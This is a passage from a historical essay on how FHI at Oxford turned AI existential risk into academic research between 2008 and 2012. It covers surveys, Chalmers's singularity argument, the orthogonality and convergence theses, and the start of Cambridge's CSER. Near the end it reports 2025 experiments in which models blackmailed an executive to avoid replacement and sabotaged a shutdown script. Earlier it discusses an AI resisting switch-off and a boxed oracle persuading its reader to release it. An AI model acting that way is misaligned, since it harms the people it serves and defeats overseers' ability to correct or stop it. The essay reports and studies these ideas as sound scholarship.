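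The anthropologist Steve Rayner went further, arguing that modern predictions of doom claim a scientific basis but share two features with traditional prophecies. In both, a power greater than ordinary people, such as gods, ancestors or nature, is about to intervene in human affairs, and people must reform their behaviour to avert the disaster or prepare for a better order after it. His examples ranged from medieval sects and Melanesian cargo cults to far-left groups and environmentalists. FHI could hardly treat Rayner as an outsider, because he directed the James Martin Institute, a co-sponsor of the conference, and was a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

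He also had a theory about who believes such predictions. As Sandberg summarised it a few days later in his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), groups that value equality tend to expect catastrophe, while people who favour competition and markets tend not to. An argument about risk may therefore be partly about how society should be run.

Yudkowsky argued that a superhuman power is coming and that our survival depends on whether we prepare properly. This fits Rayner's pattern rather well, although Rayner's abstract does not mention AI. The argument could still be right, since a warning about an asteroid would fit the pattern too, and astronomers can check that with a telescope. But nobody had a comparable check for AI, so a sceptic had more reason to suspect that people found the argument convincing partly because the story was appealing.

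Dave Frame, who had written on climate for the book, told the meeting that researchers were getting too much money and publicity for studying spectacular disasters, compared with more likely but duller ones (Brooks, 2008, *The end of the world is not nigh*, *New Scientist*). Bostrom had made the opposite complaint in 2002. They may both have been right, because catastrophic climate scenarios could be fashionable without anyone funding work on human extinction in general.

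### When the safety calculation may be wrong

FHI's own contribution to the programme was *Probing the Improbable*, a paper by its researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008). They considered what we should believe when scientists tell us that a disaster is extremely unlikely. They argued that the scientists' figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and that when the figure is very small, a mistake in that reasoning is the greater worry.

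Let D stand for the disaster and S for a sound safety argument. The bar in the formula means "given":

P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S)

A safety report gives only P(D | S), the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. Suppose this is 10^-9, the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under 10^-9, and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. The total is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

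One in a thousand is at the low end of the range from a statistical study of medical journals, which suggested that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal were watched as closely as the best ones. Ord and his colleagues divided mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation, and gave examples of each. In an example of a model mistake, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

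Their main case was the particle accelerator. Dar and his colleagues had estimated the risk from the collider on Long Island at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed, after the collider had been running for five years, that it overlooked the bias that comes from our own survival.

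However, this example also shows that a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they put the risk below 10^-12 a year, lower than the original estimate.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN was due to start later that summer. In his lecture, Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If Ord and his colleagues were right, such a number is of little use, since nobody's knowledge of physics is that reliable. They had a higher opinion of Mangano's written case with Steven Giddings, in which each argument was meant to hold even if the one before it failed. Mangano and Giddings argued first that any black holes would evaporate, then that any that did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge. If both arguments failed,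 the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still show that such black holes grow too slowly to matter.

Ord and colleagues still concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of killing all 6.5 billion people has to stay below 1,000 / (6.5 × 10^9), or about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

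They answered two objections. The first was that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than stated. They replied that when the stated risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. The second was that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They replied that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

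The second reply makes it easier to see the argument's weakness, which is that the result depends on P(D | not S), the chance of disaster if the safety case fails, and the formula doesn't help estimate it. If we put it at 10^-9 in the first example instead of 10^-3, the second term shrinks to 10^-12 and the published figure stands. Whether 10^-3 is sensible depends on whether anyone has described a plausible way for the disaster to happen. The paper is convincing as a warning against taking tiny probabilities at face value, but less convincing as a method for replacing them. Sandberg himself reported that nobody at the conference took disasters from physics experiments seriously.

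The paper came out in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. It gave FHI a result that risk analysts could use without accepting any claims about superintelligence or the value of future generations. The result did not apply directly to AI, because there was no calculation of the risk from AI to correct.

### The survey

People had only guesses about the risk from AI, and Sandberg and Bostrom set out to collect some. In an informal questionnaire at the conference, they asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median (middle) answers.

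| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
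| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI ranks near the bottom of the first column and ties for the top of the last. The median estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many participants thought a superintelligence that killed a billion people would kill everyone. By contrast, they thought a natural pandemic that killed a million people was more likely than not, but one that killed everyone was extremely unlikely.

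AI came joint first in the survey, which is striking because only one of the 21 lectures was about it. But the respondents had chosen to spend a long weekend discussing global catastrophe, and many presumably came because they already took Bostrom's work seriously. Sandberg and Bostrom did not give the number of respondents, although they plotted the individual answers as dots. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Omitting those would raise the medians, probably more for an exotic risk like AI than for war.

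The survey also did not ask how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100, which made its risk estimates hard to interpret. A person who thought such AI was certain to arrive but fairly safe could answer 5 per cent, and so could someone who gave it a one in ten chance of arriving and a roughly even chance of causing disaster if it did. These two views have different implications for what to do.

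Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and mentioned several likely biases. Sandberg criticized the method more bluntly in his blog post, writing that asking people to estimate likelihoods invites bias and politics and lets them confuse how probable something is with how much it worries them.

The answers appear roughly consistent. If the eight listed causes were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997, or about 0.84. That leaves a 16 per cent chance of extinction, not far below the 19 per cent that participants gave for extinction from any cause. The gap might reflect dangers missing from the list. Participants suggested several, including world dictatorship, climate disasters and asteroids.

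The agreement offers little reassurance. The categories overlap, since nuclear wars are also wars and an army might use nanotechnology weapons or an engineered disease, so the product counts some disasters twice. Medians also don't combine the way one person's probabilities do. If three people each give a different danger a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and the other two dangers no chance, the median for every danger is zero, yet all three people put the total risk at 10 per cent.

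### The day with the officials

On Monday 21 July, 28 people, most of them from the conference, met for a workshop on what governments should do. Tickell chaired it and Martin attended. The guests from the British government were Dan Hamza-Goodacre, who worked on climate adaptation at the environment department, and John Tesh of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that prepares for emergencies.

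*Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists six recommendations, including that the government do more to control highly enriched uranium and support an international process for assessing the risks of biotechnology. It also recommends better forecasting methods, such as having one team of experts attack the conclusions of another, which Ord and his colleagues had recommended too. None of the six mentions AI, although Yudkowsky attended the workshop. The record's only reference to AI is in Bostrom's list of what the book covered.

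Tesh's talk helps explain why. His unit was about to publish a National Risk Register covering dangers that might strike Britain within five years. A participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not arise for 15 years or more, but that people would have to start preparing for them now. Tesh answered that his unit could look further ahead, but that a five-year assessment identified most common risks early enough. Potter could ask the same officials for specific action on uranium, whereas Yudkowsky wanted mathematical research on a machine nobody knew how to build, and a civil servant could do little with that request in 2008.

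### The press and the afterlife of the figures

Journalists found AI easier to use in their coverage. *Humans and Machines Will Merge in the Future* (Farrar, 2008), a CNN preview, quoted Bostrom's warning that a mistake with superintelligent machines could cause human extinction. Bailey ended his reports by contrasting nuclear war, which the speakers did not expect to wipe out humanity, with AI and nanotechnology, which might. Brooks, the most cheerful, told *New Scientist* readers that "we may never have been safer" and listed AI and nanotechnology among the threats that nobody could yet measure.

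Oxford gave AI less prominence. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page lists nanotechnology, insurance and supernovae among the topics, but not AI. The University of Oxford's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* series has recordings of seven talks, but not Yudkowsky's.

People quoted the survey long after the press coverage ended, because for some time there was little else to quote. Online readers disagreed about which way the 5 per cent estimate was biased. Some pointed out that a conference on catastrophe attracts people who expect one. Others thought it significant that a meeting full of experts on asteroids, bombs and germs had put AI at more than a quarter of the total risk. Bostrom cited the 19 per cent in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he called the survey an informal poll and warned that its respondents might not represent experts more widely.

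## Turning AI risk into academic research at Oxford, 2009 to 2012

### A chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, people at FHI had discussed AI for years and counted it among the risks that worried them most, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. The chapter soon got "out of hand" as Bostrom kept finding more problems, especially with machines that improve themselves. It became a research project and then a book of its own, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

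A study group at the institute discussed the drafts, and its members wrote separate papers on points that came up. The group studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle the whole range of tasks people can.

FHI's own reports changed subject at about the same time. The institute's *Archived Papers* lists three technical reports from 2008: the survey of catastrophic risks, the record of the policy workshop and the roadmap for brain emulation. The next is *Utility Indifference* (2010) by Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician whom FHI hired the following year. Armstrong addressed the problem that an AI with a goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it will achieve less once it is off. He proposed adjusting the goal so that the AI's expected score would be the same either way. If the AI expected to score 100 by running and 20 if someone switched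 it off, its designers could give it 80 extra points for being off, and it would have no reason to guard the switch or to press it.

FHI used this series for papers that were too short, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal, and in 2010 these still included work on how to control an AI.

### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a leading philosopher from outside FHI best known for his work on consciousness, spoke about the intelligence explosion at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. "Singularity" was the popular name for the intelligence explosion and for several vaguer ideas about accelerating technology. The blog post *David Chalmers and the Singularity* (2009) complained that Chalmers would not define his main terms in one of his talks, "a pretty grave sin" in philosophy.

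In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defined "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He defined "AI++", or superintelligence, as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. Unless something prevents it, people will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again unless something prevents it.
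3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, on the same condition.

Therefore, unless something prevents it, superintelligence will arrive within centuries.

Chalmers used the word "defeater" only for something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and a working emulation would be AI. He cited Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap on how this might happen. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do so much faster. Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine that acts like a superintelligence will transform the world whatever goes on inside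 it. This let him set aside the view of some philosophers that a machine could behave like a person without understanding anything. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Premise 2 depends on whether people create AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because people cannot make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Machine learning probably is, since programmers can improve the learning process and run it for longer. Emulation, his main route to premise 1, is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. It therefore gives little direct support to premise 2, but Chalmers answered that emulations running on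 fast hardware could help people find an extendible method.

Premise 3 is Good's argument from 1965. Chalmers identified the assumption it needs, which he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the 49th generation after the first is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence levels off at about 21 per cent above where it started. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy had left open whether this thesis holds, but Chalmers stated it as a premise that a critic could deny.

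Chalmers also tried to avoid relying on a single measurable "intelligence", an idea many psychologists reject. His argument needs only some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities will also grow if they increase with programming ability, which Chalmers thought more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

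The long timescale made the conclusion easier to accept but less urgent. Prinz (2013), one of the philosophers who replied, took it to mean that AI++ would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then alive unless people learned to live much longer.

### What the replies attacked

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's count, philosophers wrote nine of them and AI researchers wrote eight. In his response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he counted four that fully endorsed a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected the idea outright. A symposium attracts people who find its subject interesting, so these figures are weak evidence of what either profession thought.

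Some sceptics attacked premise 1. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who had directed another of the first institutes in Martin's School, argued in *The singularity* (Greenfield 2012) that neurons constantly adapt to new situations, which makes it hard to copy a brain as if it were built from fixed parts. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, thought the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries. He guessed that people could simulate individual cells and their connections by 2100, the remaining structure within another century, and the body and its surroundings within a century after that.

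Bostrom and Shulman found a weakness in the argument from evolution, using reasoning that Ćirković had applied to disasters in the 2008 volume. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so our existence is poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Chalmers thought this raised enough doubt to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to premise 3, pointing out that a series of ever smaller gains can continue for ever without passing a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each new machine has to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This defends the argument's logic, but it does not show that anyone will be able to keep building such machines. Chalmers acknowledged that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator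 had concentrated on it.

Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, since culture was already increasing human intelligence and test scores were rising. Chalmers replied that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might give people AI+ levels of ability, but not an advantage as large as a person's over a mouse.

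Among the contributors, McDermott thought people should worry about the environment and nuclear war instead, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought they should worry about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there is even a one per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. FHI had hired two people to work on the subject.

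The symposium gave much less attention to safety, FHI's main concern. By Chalmers's count, only three of the 26 articles were mainly about how to make a singularity turn out well. Three others were mainly about consciousness, including one in which Dennett treated Chalmers's paper as a mystery story whose real subject was Chalmers's philosophy of mind. But the debate gave others work to cite. In 2006, Yudkowsky had known of no major works on AI risk. Six years later, Muehlhauser (2012), who ran the Singularity Institute, could refer readers to Chalmers and to Bostrom's forthcoming book for the full arguments.

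### The conference of January 2011

FHI held its first Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg calls it the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI, which is a little generous. On the Future of Humanity Institute's programme, the first day is a symposium on a philosopher's book about the unity of consciousness, and most of the second is about intelligence in groups, societies and emotions. AI had the Sunday to itself, with seven talks:

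| Speaker | Affiliation on the programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Blaschko | Oxford | Statistics of the visual world and artificial vision |
| Benjamin Kuipers | University of Michigan | Why machines must learn the foundations of knowledge |
| Moshe Looks | Google | Simple statistical models and what comes after them |
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | The control problem for superintelligence |
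| Demis Hassabis | University College London | Combining neuroscience and machine learning to build AGI |
| Randal Koene | Halcyon Molecular and Carboncopies | Minds that do not depend on a biological brain |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | Why friendly AI is "not that simple" |

Only one lecture at FHI's 2008 conference was about AI, but the Sunday speakers in 2011 included people who built AI systems for a living. Hassabis had just co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, although the programme lists only his university post. He spoke straight after Bostrom's talk on how to control AGI, and described how he hoped to build it.

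Only Bostrom and Yudkowsky had safety as their announced subject. The others covered machine perception, learning and the role of a body in intelligence, according to a passage from FHI's conference report that a reader quoted under *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference* on LessWrong. Looks argued that the enormous data sets then becoming available might lead to forms of statistical "intelligence" very unlike the traditional idea of AI.

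On the Monday a smaller group met in the boardroom of the Ashmolean Museum to discuss part of Bostrom's manuscript. FHI required everyone to read about 125 pages beforehand. The four sessions were titled Leadup, Powers, Dynamics and Default Outcomes, so within about two years of starting, Bostrom had drafted an argument that covered superintelligence from its approach to its likely results. Critics could read it more than three years before publication. He also tried out the material in talks. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Invited Speaker* (2015) records one on the control problem, given to a student society at Balliol College that October.

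### Thirty-five forecasts

On the Sunday, FHI asked the audience when human-level machine intelligence might arrive. It had not asked in its 2008 survey when, or whether, superintelligent AI would arrive. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants gave the years by which they thought it had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

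| Chance that it exists | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 |
| 90% | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 |

Thirty-five people replied, about 41 per cent of those eligible. Eight worked in AI or robotics, eight in other computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and from fields as varied as literature and physics. Two gave answers implying that such a machine was impossible. On average, respondents had already thought about these questions almost enough to call them a minor research interest, so the sample was not typical of academics.

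The participants also divided 100 per cent among possible consequences, from extremely good to extremely bad. The totals were high at both ends because many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, not because optimists disagreed with pessimists. Giving weight to both is roughly what Yudkowsky meant when he called AI a positive *and* negative factor in global risk.

Participants also answered a question about what milestone would show that human-level AI was less than five years away. Their suggestions included a simulated monkey brain, an AI with the abilities of a toddler, an AI that could do AI research as well as a person, and an AI victory in an Oxford Union-style debate. One participant thought the milestone had already been reached. It was hard to plan to wait for a warning when participants agreed so little on what would count as one.

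Sandberg and Bostrom said readers should take the results with "a large grain of salt", since there were few answers and groups of visitors probably held similar views. The dates were somewhat later than those from a 2009 survey at a conference of AGI researchers. The median year in that survey for an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation, was 2040. Participants in the later survey also gave the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* a month later, and their median answer was 64.5 per cent. Watson won, though this is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts for 2050 are.

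Sandberg announced the results in a blog post titled *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011). The report was more sober. Its main finding was that a group with a strong interest in the subject thought human-level AI was a serious possibility by the middle of the century, and was very unsure whether it would be good or bad.

### New staff and a broader programme

Armstrong joined FHI's staff in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both as technical AI safety researchers. Eric Drexler, the theorist who had made nanotechnology famous, also joined in 2011. In 2002, Bostrom had ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above AI as a risk, but by the time Drexler arrived, FHI was turning to AI.

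In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Its builders could cut it off from networks and machinery, but somebody would have to read its answers, and a superintelligence might persuade that person to let it out. The article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal that both philosophers and computer scientists read, so work on controlling AI no longer had to go into FHI's own report series.

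The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology began in 2011 and gave FHI its second grant from the School. Its stated mission was to study long-range technological change and its possible effects on society. This was broad enough to cover research on superintelligence without requiring anyone at the School to endorse the idea. The ENHANCE project had similarly left researchers some time for catastrophic risk.

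Sandberg recalls that the programme "developed in unexpected directions". Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used it to estimate which occupations computers might take over. Their figure of 47 per cent of jobs became widely cited and, according to Sandberg, misunderstood. Automation was the part of AI's future that had interested Martin in 2005. The programme also brought in the philosopher Vincent Müller, to whom Sandberg gives much of the credit for FHI's later AI conferences.

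### Almost any goal

Bostrom published an important part of his book's argument two years before the book. "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), also in *Minds and Machines*, contains two claims that Yudkowsky had made less formally in the 2008 volume. Bostrom named and defined them so that other philosophers could say exactly what they disagreed with.

He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In one of his examples, a superintelligence wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. On this view, greater intelligence would make the machine better at counting sand but would not give it a different goal, such as practising medicine.

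The thesis follows easily from David Hume's theory that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who knows that a glass holds water will drink only if he also wants water. Many philosophers disagree and think that some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is cruel, can motivate people without a separate desire. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if they are right. A very intelligent machine might have a desire to count sand that is strong enough to outweigh such beliefs, it might never form them, or its mind might contain nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

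Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant object that a fully rational agent would discover morality by thinking. András Kornai argued for this at FHI's conference in December 2012, using a proof by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. In Gewirth's proof, anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a certain level of well-being to do so, and therefore has to claim a right to them. Since the only ground for this claim is being an agent, consistency requires granting the same right to every other agent, including human beings.

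Even if the proof is sound, a machine could understand every step and still go back to its counting, just as a fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong. Bostrom also distinguished intelligence, as he used the word, from a richer notion of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man's preferences seem irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, and Bostrom feared that kind of ability in the service of the wrong goal.

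Müller later used this distinction to criticize the wider argument for AI risk in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022), written with Michael Cannon. They argued that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that can outwit people at everything must have general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, but in their view the orthogonality thesis is plausible only if intelligence means skill in finding means to a goal. A defender can answer that the machine could reason about ethics as well as any philosopher, for instance to predict what people will do, without letting its conclusions change its aims. That seems possible, though we can't infer from it what machines trained in a particular way will do.

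In a 2013 paper, Armstrong put the burden of proof on critics of the thesis. He argued that to deny it, they must hold that for some goal, nobody could ever build an efficient machine that pursues it, even if a whole society badly wanted one and tried for a million years. This is a strong defence of the claim about what is possible, but it does not show that engineers are likely to build a dangerous machine by accident. That likelihood also depends on how well they can choose and check the machine's goals.

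Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, raised a different doubt, that a superintelligence might not be an agent with goals at all. The thesis would then remain true of agents but might not apply to the machines people actually built. Drexler developed a related idea at FHI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that many separate AI services could do most of the useful work without any single system that has goals of its own. Müller also wondered whether anything can have real goals without the capacity for pleasure and pain. If not, we would have to treat a machine with goals ethically, and not only work out how to control it.

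### The same means to different ends

Bostrom's other claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals in many different situations. He named five such aims, similar to the "basic AI drives" that Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, had listed in 2008. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, and the last column gives examples of them.

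| Intermediate aim | Why it helps with most goals | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that no longer exists cannot work for its goal | A successor would pursue the goal just as well |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would work for something else | Others will cooperate only if it changes |
| Greater intelligence | Better decisions | The improvement costs more than it is worth |
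| Better technology | More results from the same materials | The goal is almost complete |
| More resources | More material and energy to use | Stronger rivals would punish the attempt |

A machine that counts sand and one that calculates the digits of pi have entirely different goals, but both would do better with more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. At the December 2012 conference, Omohundro used the example of a machine built only to win at chess. It might break into other computers or rob banks, because extra computing power and money would help it play better.

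Bostrom needed both theses for his conclusion. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence with no concern for people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, such a machine would have a reason to take what people need to live, even if it isn't hostile to them.

Hanson did not think conflict had to follow. In his commentary on Chalmers, he compared the arrival of intelligent machines to ordinary tension between generations, which people manage with laws and contracts. An agent surrounded by equals has a reason to trade with them rather than rob them. Chalmers replied that people might have little to offer a much more powerful machine, and that it might have little reason to respect their laws. Convergence is therefore most worrying if one machine or group of machines gets far ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2008 about whether that would happen.

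A simple case shows why one might expect convergence. Suppose a machine can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we rank the four outcomes at random, the best one requires staying on three times out of four. Staying on is therefore best for most goals, even though nobody told the machine to value its own survival. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But being switched off is still best for one goal in four, and designers do not pick goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep those desires and leave more choices open. He found no such tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the convergence thesis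 only weakly supports a forecast of catastrophe.

Experiments in 2025 tested whether language models behave this way. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. When Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to finish a set of problems. The figure fell to 7 of 100 when o3 was told to allow the shutdown. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The experiments show that models sometimes act as Bostrom predicted, but not whether they were reasoning from their goals, misreading their instructions or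 acting out a familiar kind of story.

### Two conferences in December 2012

FHI held its second Winter Intelligence Conference at St Anne's College from 8 to 11 December 2012, in two parts. The first was AGI-12, the fifth annual meeting of researchers who wanted to build AGI. The second, AGI-Impacts, was FHI's own conference on what might happen if they succeeded. Armstrong said in the University of Oxford's *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence* that millions of pounds were going into AI research, but that people had given "relatively little thought" to its safety and ethics.

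Few AI researchers would have travelled to Oxford just to hear that their work was dangerous, so holding the two meetings together helped to reach them. About 150 came to AGI-12, and Müller reports that the vast majority stayed for the other conference. They had already heard from Bostrom by then, since PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists his keynote on controlling superintelligence for the first afternoon.

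AGI-Impacts also followed normal academic practice. *AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December*, a LessWrong post, announced a call for papers and a prize offered by the Singularity Institute. The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after blind review. Nine papers, including Omohundro's keynote, passed a further review and came out in 2014 in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Only two of the nine had an author from FHI. Bostrom had found no AI journal article to cite on badly programmed superintelligence in 2002, so a special issue of an AI journal was progress.

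Some of the papers criticized the field's own habits. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous predictions about AI, including one of Omohundro's, and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Miles Brundage argued that giving a machine ethical rules has serious limits, because the difficulties lie in ethics itself as well as in the programming.

The audience was still a minority within AI. Müller wrote that nearly all researchers worked on specialised tasks, often without calling their work AI, and the AGI community had formed because its members wanted to return to AI's original aim of general intelligence. FHI had persuaded this community, whose members most expected AGI, to listen to a discussion of its dangers, but had yet to persuade those who thought AGI too remote to discuss.

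Müller also noticed a change in vocabulary. Only one submission had "singularity" in its title, and none of the published authors used the word for the future of AI. He thought that, except in Chalmers's paper and the debate around it, academics now associated the word with techno-optimism and amateur enthusiasm. They preferred terms such as "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute soon dropped the word from its name.

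But Müller, who had organised the conference with Bostrom, questioned whether rigorous work on the risks of superintelligence was possible yet, since nobody knew what form it would take. He warned that without great care the results could look "more like theological speculation" than science or analytic philosophy. He still thought cautious progress was better than none, because even a three per cent chance of disaster would justify the research, just as a three per cent chance of a crash would justify getting off a plane.

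Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, had handled the practical side of the conference. That year he was also helping to set up the new centre at Cambridge.

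## Setting up a second centre at Cambridge, 2011 to 2012

### A taxi in Copenhagen

CSER grew out of a chance meeting in Copenhagen in August 2011, at a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on basic problems in physics. Tallinn gave a talk on AI there. He told the audience he had no doubt that people would soon create machines more intelligent than themselves. He feared that these machines would wipe humanity out, and he wished more people would think about the risk.

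A physicist who had heard the talk replied the next day in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She thought AI was much further off than Tallinn believed, because the hard part would be building a machine that ran as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also expected a truly intelligent species to value life, and asked why she should mind if one replaced us, provided nobody suffered in the transition. A reader answered with the "paperclip maximizer", factory software that becomes highly intelligent but still has making paperclips as its only goal, so it takes the Earth apart to make more. She replied that such a machine would learn the benefits of diversity. Bostrom addressed this disagreement a year later with his orthogonality thesis. The physicist admitted that she was not taking the subject very seriously, although she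 thought Tallinn had raised a good point.

Price was also at the conference. He had written books on time and the philosophy of physics, and according to CSER he directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney from 2002 to 2012. He shared a taxi to the conference dinner with Tallinn and asked what Tallinn was working on. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Two months before the essay, in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the centre, Price had said that Tallinn felt *more* likely to die from AI than from either disease, though only in his pessimistic moments.

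Price gave both versions more than a year after the journey. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Britain, so even the weaker version implies a risk several times the median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction through AI in FHI's 2008 survey.

Price already knew of Good's intelligence explosion, but he was surprised to meet someone who found it so pressing and also had "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". Tallinn had studied physics and then written file-sharing and telephone software, which did not make him an authority on superintelligence, and his views on AI owed a good deal to Yudkowsky's writings. But professors who had never looked at Yudkowsky's website had heard of Skype. When Price later took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued up to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with their grandchildren.

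### Three founders

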